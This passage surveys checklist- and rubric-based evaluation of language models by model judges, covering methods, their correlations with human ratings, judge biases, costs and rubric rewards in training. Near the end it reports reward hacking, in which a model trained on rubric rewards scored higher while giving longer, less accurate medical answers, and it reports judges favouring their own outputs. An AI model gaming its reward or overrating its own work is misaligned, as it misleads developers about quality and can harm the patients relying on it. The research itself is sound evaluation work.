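2. People write a yes-or-no question for each part, such as whether all the words are spelled correctly.
3. GPT-4o adds questions. Some cover another aspect, such as whether every sentence is complete. Others are more detailed, such as whether the names of people and places are spelled correctly.
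4. GPT-4o removes questions that repeat others, don't fit the criterion, or for which a yes wouldn't mean higher quality.
5. The judge answers the remaining questions, and the share of yes answers is the score.

Lee and colleagues kept people in the first two steps because models often misread the benchmark's definitions, for example by confusing coherence with fluency.

The first version of the paper, from March 2024, contained only a preliminary test. A 2025 revision tested 12 judges and compared CheckEval with G-Eval and SEEval, which both ask for a score from 1 to 5. These are some of the average Spearman correlations with people's ratings on SummEval:

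| Judge | G-Eval | SEEval | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Mistral Small | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

CheckEval had the highest correlation of any method when used with 11 of the 12 judges. It helped most with judges that did badly under the other methods, and made little difference with those that already scored well. With Mistral Large, the best judge, SEEval was slightly ahead on Kendall's tau, 0.50 to 0.48.

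The paper puts more emphasis on agreement between judges. Across all 12 judges, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 with CheckEval, 0.09 with G-Eval and 0.08 with SEEval. But this comparison may not be fair, because Lee and colleagues seem to have measured CheckEval's agreement on single questions and the other methods' agreement on scores. CheckEval's alpha equals its kappa for every group of judges, as it would for a large set of yes-or-no answers. Lee and colleagues report that the answer format doesn't explain the whole improvement, but judges could agree on most questions and still rank summaries differently.

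Three people answered the same checklist questions about 20 summaries. Their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with the original human ratings, and the checklist scores from three large judge models correlated with the people's scores at 0.72 to 0.73. The models seem to have answered much as people would. Much of the remaining disagreement with the original ratings may arise because the checklist doesn't measure quite what the original raters did, but 20 summaries are too few to be sure.

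Removing the model-written questions lowered the average correlation only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.46 on SummEval and from 0.55 to 0.53 on Topical-Chat. The questions that people wrote accounted for most of the correlation, which is encouraging for a developer who has time to write only a few.

Pereira, Assumpçao and Lotufo (2024) automated more of the process in *Check-Eval*, a separate method with almost the same name. They had a language model generate the checklist as well as apply it, with or without a reference text, and also reported higher correlations with human judgments than G-Eval's.

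### WildBench

A fixed checklist for fluency can't show whether a chatbot did what a particular user asked. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,024 difficult requests from real conversations and gave each one its own checklist. One user wanted a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with plenty of data and some references to ancient Indian history. The checklist for this request covers each of these requirements, as well as clear structure, which the user never mentioned.

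The researchers had both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus draft questions so that the checklists would not depend on one model's criteria for quality. They then combined the drafts into lists of 5 to 10 questions and reviewed them by hand.

The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, receives the checklist in its prompt. It describes the response's strengths and weaknesses, then gives a score from 1 to 10. In a second version, it compares the response with one from a baseline model and decides whether it is much better, slightly better, tied, slightly worse or much worse. A slight win becomes a tie if the winning response is more than 500 characters longer. The judge compares each model with three baselines of different strength.

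These are the Pearson correlations with Chatbot Arena's ratings on hard English prompts:

| Benchmark | Top 6 models | All 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench, comparisons | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| WildBench, scores | 0.955 | 0.940 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.951 |

WildBench's scores beat AlpacaEval's on the top six models. They don't when all 14 are included, even though AlpacaEval has easier prompts and no checklists. The benchmarks differ in too many ways for this table to show whether checklists help.

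Lin and colleagues tested whether WildBench's checklists help by removing them from the scoring prompt. The correlation across all the models fell from 0.925 to 0.905. (They don't explain why the first figure is lower than the 0.940 in their main results.) With so few models, a difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. WildBench's good results probably owe more to its realistic prompts and its use of several baselines than to its checklists.

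### BiGGen Bench

BiGGen Bench gives each prompt its own rubric instead of a checklist. Its 765 prompts cover nine abilities, including reasoning, planning, safety and tool use. One prompt tests whether a model can predict what people will do from what they know. Its rubric is based on whether the response predicts that Emma will persuade Max not to break a castle by reminding him of an earlier experience, a detail that a general helpfulness rubric would miss.

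For *The BIGGEN BENCH*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2025) began with 385 prompts written by people, each with a reference answer and a five-level rubric. They showed these to GPT-4 as examples and had it write 385 more. To keep the new prompts varied, they had GPT-4 write five candidates each time and kept the one least similar to the existing prompts. Two people then reviewed each item. Items that one reviewer rejected were revised, and the five that both rejected were dropped.

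The researchers compared five judges with human graders on 3,236 responses. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average Pearson correlation, 0.623. It did best on grounding, which tests whether a response sticks to the information supplied (0.718), and worst on predicting what people think and do (0.478). Prometheus 2 reached only 0.471, but further training on GPT-4's feedback raised this to 0.577.

Replacing the prompt-specific rubrics with FLASK's skills or MT-Bench's general criteria lowered the correlation with human graders for both judges tested. The retrained Prometheus 2 correlated better with human graders when using prompt-specific rubrics than GPT-4 Turbo did when using general criteria, so good criteria can partly make up for a weaker judge. If the human graders used the same prompt-specific rubrics, though, judges that also used them had a built-in advantage.

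FLASK's skills did worse than the general criteria, the opposite of what Ye and colleagues had found. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because FLASK chose its skills first and then matched them to suitable prompts, whereas BiGGen Bench started from the prompts. A developer who borrows someone else's list of criteria may therefore get worse results than one who asks for an overall score.

### TICK

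TICK, which Cook and colleagues released in October 2024, works like InFoBench, except that a model reads the instruction and writes the questions.

The method depends on whether a model's questions are as good as a person's. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) compared questions written by GPT-4o with InFoBench's human-written ones. More than half of the 274 questions examined had an equivalent on the other list. For example, both lists included a question about whether a recommendation letter was about 250 words long. Questions that only the model wrote often covered something important that the instruction left unstated, while those that only people wrote tended to check the format. A developer who relies on a model's list should probably check that it covers the format.

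Cook and colleagues found that the judge agreed exactly with people 52.2% of the time when it used TICK, up from 46.4% when it scored responses directly. Model-written checklists also helped human raters agree with each other when scoring responses to WildBench's requests. Their agreement rose from 0.194 to 0.256, which is still low.

A model can also use TICK to improve its own answers. It writes a checklist for the instruction, checks its draft against the list and rewrites it to fix any failures. This raised scores on LiveBench's reasoning tasks by 7.8 percentage points. Alternatively, the model can write several answers and keep the one that passes the most checklist questions, which raised scores on WildBench by 6.3 points.

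The LiveBench result is more convincing than the WildBench result because LiveBench grades answers against known solutions. WildBench's judge also uses model-written checklists, so choosing answers by checklist might raise the score without making the answers more useful to people.

### RocketEval and small judges

Small models are cheap to run as judges, but many judge poorly. Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *RocketEval*. When they had Qwen2 1.5B answer the same WildBench checklist questions three times, its answers to more than half were inconsistent. Its answers to earlier questions also influenced its later ones. Asking for an analysis before the score didn't help much, because the small judges wrote poor analyses.

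Small models could, however, make use of a good analysis. When Qwen2 1.5B received GPT-4o's analysis of a response, its agreement with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts rose from 36.4% to 58.2%. But having GPT-4o analyze every response costs about as much as using GPT-4o as the judge.

RocketEval's solution is to have GPT-4o write 5 to 10 questions for each prompt, once, and reuse them for every model's response. The small judge answers each question in a separate call, so one answer can't affect the next. Instead of counting yes or no, the method uses the judge's confidence:

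score for a question = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the question scores 0.75. The response's score is the average of its question scores. Developers who have human scores for some responses can also use those scores to learn how much weight to give each question.

The table shows how often each judge matched people's verdicts on MT-Bench, including ties. Random guessing would match 33.3% of verdicts and GPT-4o matched 66.6%, while two people agreed with each other 64.7% of the time.

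| Judge | Analysis, then score | Six fixed questions | RocketEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55.6% | 46.9% | 63.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | 57.8% | 53.1% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.1% | 46.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 37.9% | 43.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.6% | 36.5% | 33.6% |

The third column is a control in which the judge answered the same six questions about every response, on qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth. These questions made the two larger judges worse, so the benefit came from writing questions for each prompt, not just from splitting up the judgment. Llama 3.2 1B was apparently too weak to benefit even from the prompt-specific questions.

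Some of the checklist questions contain the answer. For example, if the prompt is to give the date 15 days after Christmas 2024, one checklist question is whether the response includes "Jan 9 2025", so the small judge only has to look for that date. A checklist like this includes a reference answer, and reference answers had helped judges a lot in the FLASK and Prometheus experiments. Wei and colleagues didn't test whether a plain reference answer from GPT-4o would have worked as well.

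The evidence is less clear for ranking whole models. With Gemma 2 2B as the judge, RocketEval raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking of 12 models from 0.818 to 0.965, close to GPT-4o's 0.979. But for Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation was slightly lower with RocketEval (0.944) than when the judge gave a score with no analysis (0.951).

Running WildBench 1,000 times would cost about $3,400 with GPT-4o as the judge and $71 with Llama 3 8B, including $2.87 for the checklists.

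### When did checklists help?

Furuhashi and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether a judge needs a checklist. GPT-4o wrote checklists in six ways, including with TICK's prompt, with half or one and a half times as many questions, and with a round of self-criticism. Eight judges, from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, then used the checklists to pick the better response in pairs from LLMBar and similar datasets, and to score 250 responses from InFoBench from 1 to 5. As in WildBench, the judge gave an overall verdict after going through the checklist, so the results don't directly apply to methods that count checklist answers.

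They also tested a compromise in which the judge uses a checklist only when it seems unsure. Each judge first gave ten verdicts without a checklist. If the developer sets the threshold at three dissenting votes, a judge that prefers the first response seven times and the second three times then gets the checklist. If the judge votes nine to one, its original verdict stands.

For pairs, this selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist. All six kinds of checklist made a difference for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, but none did for four of the other judges. Using no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges, although the gains for small judges were slight.

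For direct scoring, using checklists selectively made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations. Every judge did best with some kind of checklist, but the best kind varied, and with six to choose from, at least one was likely to beat having no checklist by chance. Every judge also did worse with at least one kind than with no checklist. A developer would need some human scores to find out which kind helps.

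Checklists may help more with pairs because LLMBar's misleading examples contain a clear failure to follow the instruction, which a checklist is good at exposing. The InFoBench scores reflect experts' general impressions, which can depend on things that no checklist question covers.

### Questions that seem to do harm

To find the questions responsible, the researchers took checklists that had moved the verdicts of one small judge, Qwen2.5 7B, away from people's, and removed one question at a time. For about 40% of the questions in each dataset, removing the question brought the judge's verdicts closer to people's. Most of the changes were small.

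Furuhashi and colleagues read 204 of the most harmful checklist questions and found that 87% were reasonable. Many matched criteria people had written for the same prompts. They conclude that the problem may lie partly in the human scores, because raters don't always apply criteria they would accept as valid.

That is plausible, but their example suggests another explanation. The task was to give an email asking for a day off a more professional tone. Two of the checklists asked, in identical words, whether the new email kept a professional tone throughout. The question counted as helpful in one list and harmful in the other, although the human scores were the same. Its effect must have depended on the other questions or on chance variation in the judge's answers. A small judge may also answer a good question wrongly. Poor correlation with human scores is therefore a weak reason to delete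 a question that looks sensible.

### A test with GPT-5

All of these judges are now old. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) rebuilt several checklist methods as a software library and tested them with newer models. GPT-5 mini wrote TICK-style checklists for 100 pairs of responses from RewardBench, and GPT-5 answered the questions. The response that people preferred scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. A method that writes its questions by contrasting good and bad responses did slightly worse: the preferred response scored higher in 70 pairs and lower in 16.

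GPT-5 scored 100 summaries from SummEval using a CheckEval-style checklist. Its scores had Pearson correlations with experts' ratings of 0.81 for fluency, 0.71 for consistency, 0.69 for coherence and 0.54 for relevance.

These results show that the methods work with GPT-5, a newer judge, but not whether checklists improve its grading, because Zhou and Tan didn't have it grade the same texts without one. The TICK-style checklists scored 82.5% on the RewardBench pairs if a tie counts as half a win. In Anugraha and colleagues' tests, the much smaller Qwen3 14B judged 88.7% of RewardBench's pairs correctly without a checklist or any judge training. The two tests used different prompts and samples, so the gap is only suggestive. Part of the gap comes from the 15 ties, because two good responses can easily pass the same number of questions on a short checklist.

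## Which faults remain when a checklist or rubric is used?

### Missing criteria

Two responses can pass the same number of checklist questions and still differ a lot in quality, because counting the answers can't penalize a fault that no question covers. This invented notice passes all four questions on the landlord's checklist, which cover the day, the hours, a way to prepare and the length:

> The water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12. Fill your bathtub beforehand, because the water will be poisonous for a month afterward. Tenants who complain will lose their deposits.

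The notice with the threat and invented claims scores 100%, while a harmless notice of 53 words scores 75%. WildBench's judge could still mark the first notice down for the threat, because it gives an overall verdict. If the score is a count of the questions passed, the developer has to add questions about threats and invented claims. Although it is easy to list what a good notice should contain, nobody can list everything it shouldn't, so the next bad notice may have a fault that the new questions miss.

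Real rubrics have the same imbalance. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 12,956 rubric items by what the judge had to check. Items that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and items on whether claims are true or that penalize unwanted content carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

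Adding prohibitions to a rubric creates a different problem, because a response that says nothing passes them automatically. *Rubricon* (2026), a method for writing and refining rubrics, flags items such as "Does not fabricate data" for this reason. It recommends items that require the response to do something, such as calculating with the values in the prompt, but allows prohibitions where they are the only sensible test, such as checking that a response contains no threats to tenants.

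Sometimes a model generates the missing criterion but does not select it for the final checklist. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) studied rubrics for legal work, where a model first proposes a large pool of criteria and then selects a practical number. It concludes that selection is the main limit. A developer who finds a gap in a checklist should therefore look through the rejected criteria before asking for new ones.

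### Criteria that change during grading

People often notice a missing criterion only after reading some bad responses. For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) recruited nine practitioners who had built products with language models. In the example task, GPT-3.5 had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build automatic checks for the outputs.

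They used EvalGen, a tool the researchers had built. GPT-4 suggests pass-or-fail criteria, which the user can edit, and then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as code or as a prompt for a judge model. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that best matches those marks.

The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but had to grade outputs to work out those criteria, a problem Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them at first failed any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns.

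Participants using EvalGen could agree on a criterion but mean different things by it. They all wanted to keep hashtags out of the results, but one thought that a tweet mentioning only "#Nike" shouldn't produce Nike as an entity, while another wanted Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same code, which looked for the symbol and so matched only the second person's grades. On average, participants rated how well the finished checks matched their grades as 3.8 out of 7.

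A developer who changes a criterion after grading 60 responses should regrade those 60, because they were graded by a different standard. Developers can be tempted to keep the old standard instead. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades rather than because it seemed bad.

Shankar and colleagues studied nine people working on one task for less than an hour, which is too little to show how common criteria drift is. They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the model's outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes but raises the question of how much they reflect a real change in standards and how much a response to the particular outputs people saw.

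When a developer compares two versions of a chatbot, a checklist refined on the old version's outputs will cover the old version's faults better than the new version's, which gives the new version an unfair advantage. A sensible compromise is to read outputs from both versions, revise the questions, and then leave them unchanged during the comparison. One participant thought EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

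### Weighting the answers

Even a complete checklist can rank responses badly if it gives every question the same weight, just as adding up Branch-Solve-Merge's scores can. Suppose the landlord's developer adds a question about tone and compares two notices. The polite one gives the wrong day. The blunt one gives the right day and hours but doesn't suggest a way to prepare. The weights here are invented:

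| Question | Polite notice | Blunt notice | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the day right? | No | Yes | 1 | 5 |
| Are the hours right? | Yes | Yes | 1 | 5 |
| Does it suggest a way to prepare? | Yes | No | 1 | 2 |
| Is it 50 words or shorter? | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Is it polite? | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, the polite notice wins by 4/5 to 3/5. With unequal weights, the blunt notice wins by 11/14 to 9/14. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a response that names the wrong capital of France beats one that names Paris because the wrong response has a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping questions cause a similar problem by rewarding the same quality more than once.

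The unequal weights correct the ranking, but 64% is still too high for a notice that would lead tenants to fill their jugs on the wrong day. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes measuring this weakness by failure score retention, the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. If the day and the hours are the core criteria, retention is 80% with equal weights and 64% with unequal ones.

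A wrong day would take away more than half of the total score only if the question about the day had more weight than all the others combined. Only one question can have that much weight, so the developer can't make both the day and the hours decisive just by adjusting weights.

CFBench's solution was to fail any response that misses a primary requirement. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a less drastic one, grouping related criteria and giving credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. If the day and hours form one group worth 10 points and the other three questions form another worth 4, the polite notice gets 4/14 (29%) and the blunt one gets 10/14 (71%). The blunt notice now also loses its point for length, because it fails the other two questions in the same group.

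Weights seem to matter less when ranking whole models. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment banking work, gives its criteria weights of 1, 3, 5 or 10. Its ranking of models stayed fairly stable under other weights, including 1, 9, 25 and 100, probably because a better agent tends to do better on important and minor criteria alike. A developer deciding whether one particular notice is fit to send can't rely on this tendency.

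### Errors and bias in single answers

The judge can also get the individual questions wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts on single rubric items with the majority vote of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives percentages of all items:

| Judge and subject | Same verdict | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
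| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, medicine | 61.9 | 37.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, science | 67.5 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

The weaker judges were mostly too lenient. The researchers also sorted 53,447 items that GPT-OSS-120B or GPT-4o-mini had wrongly passed while grading a model in training. In 36.0% of cases, the judge had passed a response that met only part of a requirement. In 34.6%, it had given credit for something the response never stated. In the rest, it had accepted a loose match, as if "Tuesday morning" were enough when the question asked for Tuesday from 9 to 12. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Limiting each question to one requirement could prevent some errors of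 the first type.

**Self-preference** also affects yes-or-no answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on questions whose correct answers a program could determine. They calculated

self-preference ratio = rate of wrongly passing its own failures / rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' failures

One measure of whether a judge favors its own output is the rate at which it wrongly passes its own failures divided by the rate at which it wrongly passes other models' failures. Rates of 30% and 20%, for example, give a ratio of 1.5. On IFEval's simple requirements, such as avoiding commas, all but one of the judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On a coding benchmark, where judges decided whether a program would pass a particular test, most ratios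 were significantly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.78 and GPT-5's was 20.15.

GPT-5's high ratio is probably a ratio of two low error rates, since the model judged 97% of the coding items correctly. The ratio may not show favoritism either, because a model that misunderstands a problem when it writes a program is likely to misunderstand it again when it checks the program. The researchers ruled out the possibility that GPT-5's mistakes are simply harder for any judge to notice. They sorted the programs into four groups by how difficult they were to judge, and the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of them. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses a model to check its own work is using a poor checker.

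On HealthBench, where no program can check the answers, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the standard. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100 and the small model Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. The two Llama models showed no strong preference for their own answers. Items that penalize unwanted content were more prone to self-preference than items that reward something, which is a problem because most rubrics need more penalizing items.

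On IFEval, self-preference was much weaker with yes-or-no questions than with pairwise comparison, and about as strong as with direct scoring. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced it further but didn't eliminate it.

More recent models also favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then scored all eight answers on five criteria and ranked them, without being told which model wrote which. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias persisted when the researchers removed the criteria from the prompt. However, the judges didn't have to base their rankings on their scores, so the 1.22-place difference doesn't directly measure bias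 in the scores for each criterion.

**Position bias** can arise even when the judge reads only one response. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) shuffled the descriptions of the five scores in a rubric so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would choose the description in each position 20% of the time. When grading summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last description 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite bias, choosing the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference.

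The order of the criteria also affected the scores when the judge rated several criteria in one call. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale, and the effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests.

These effects can change which response wins. Averaging the scores from ten shuffled orders gave a different winner than the usual order did on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may only be ties that the averaging broke.

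Using a scale with only two levels didn't remove the bias, and five of the six judges were least biased with three or five levels. This result may not apply to plain yes-or-no questions, because the two levels were still written descriptions in a list. Shuffling the descriptions helped more. Averaging over ten different orders improved agreement with people. Three different orders gave 70% of that improvement, while repeating the same order ten times gave only 8%.

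### What ten answers cost

Most of these remedies require more calls to the judge. Suppose a developer wants to grade 1,000 responses:

| Method | Calls per response | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 1 | 1,000 |
| Ten questions answered together | 1 | 1,000 |
| Ten questions answered separately | 10 | 10,000 |
| Ten questions answered separately by three judges | 30 | 30,000 |

Having a model write the checklists adds only one call per prompt, as in RocketEval.

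In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using a separate call for each criterion cost 1.82 times as much as using a single call for the whole rubric when Luna was the judge, and 1.56 times as much when DeepSeek was. Without the providers' discounts for repeated prompt text, the ratios would have been 2.36 and 1.83. The ratio tended to be higher for rubrics with more criteria, but it rose much more slowly than the number of calls.

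Spending more on separate calls often improves accuracy very little. The same study compared separate calls with a single call 27 times and found a statistically significant difference in only two comparisons, about 6 percentage points in each. Separate calls reduce the halo effect, and RocketEval's small judges needed them. But on IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges answered one question at a time. A developer with a strong judge can reasonably start with a single call and test on a sample whether separate calls change the results.

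Long responses raise the price because the judge has to read the whole response for every checklist question. *Autorubric* (2026) used two judges to grade the reports that three AI research systems wrote in answer to 65 questions. The 5,586 verdicts cost $130.06, or about 33 cents for each judge to grade one report. One judge cost about a sixth as much as the other and ranked the three systems in the same order, so choosing a cheaper judge can save more than combining the checklist questions.

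### Rubrics as training rewards

By 2025, developers were using checklists on a much larger scale. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 different yes-or-no criteria, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each criterion has a weight, and an answer loses points for meeting a negative one. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used similar rubrics to train models. A language model wrote 7 to 20 weighted items for each prompt, and a judge used them to reward the trained model's answers. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a small model trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one trained on plain scores from 1 to 10. Giving the plain-score judge a reference answer raised that result to 31.7%, so about two thirds of the gain didn't require a rubric.

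A model in training can also learn to raise its rubric score without giving better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions, with GPT-OSS-120B checking the rubric items. Three stronger judges then compared its answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. No doctors compared the answers, but judges more often err by favoring long answers, so their preference for the shorter originals is fairly convincing.

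Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, and *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds new criteria as the model's faults change. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested its grouped criteria on a model that had learned to earn points for easy advice while missing the decision that mattered. When the prompt was "My baby has a fever," the model trained on an ordinary weighted sum wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. With grouped criteria, it wrote about 5,300 characters and met both. Across all the test conversations, grouping raised the score on physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still below the 54.1 the model had scored before any of this training.
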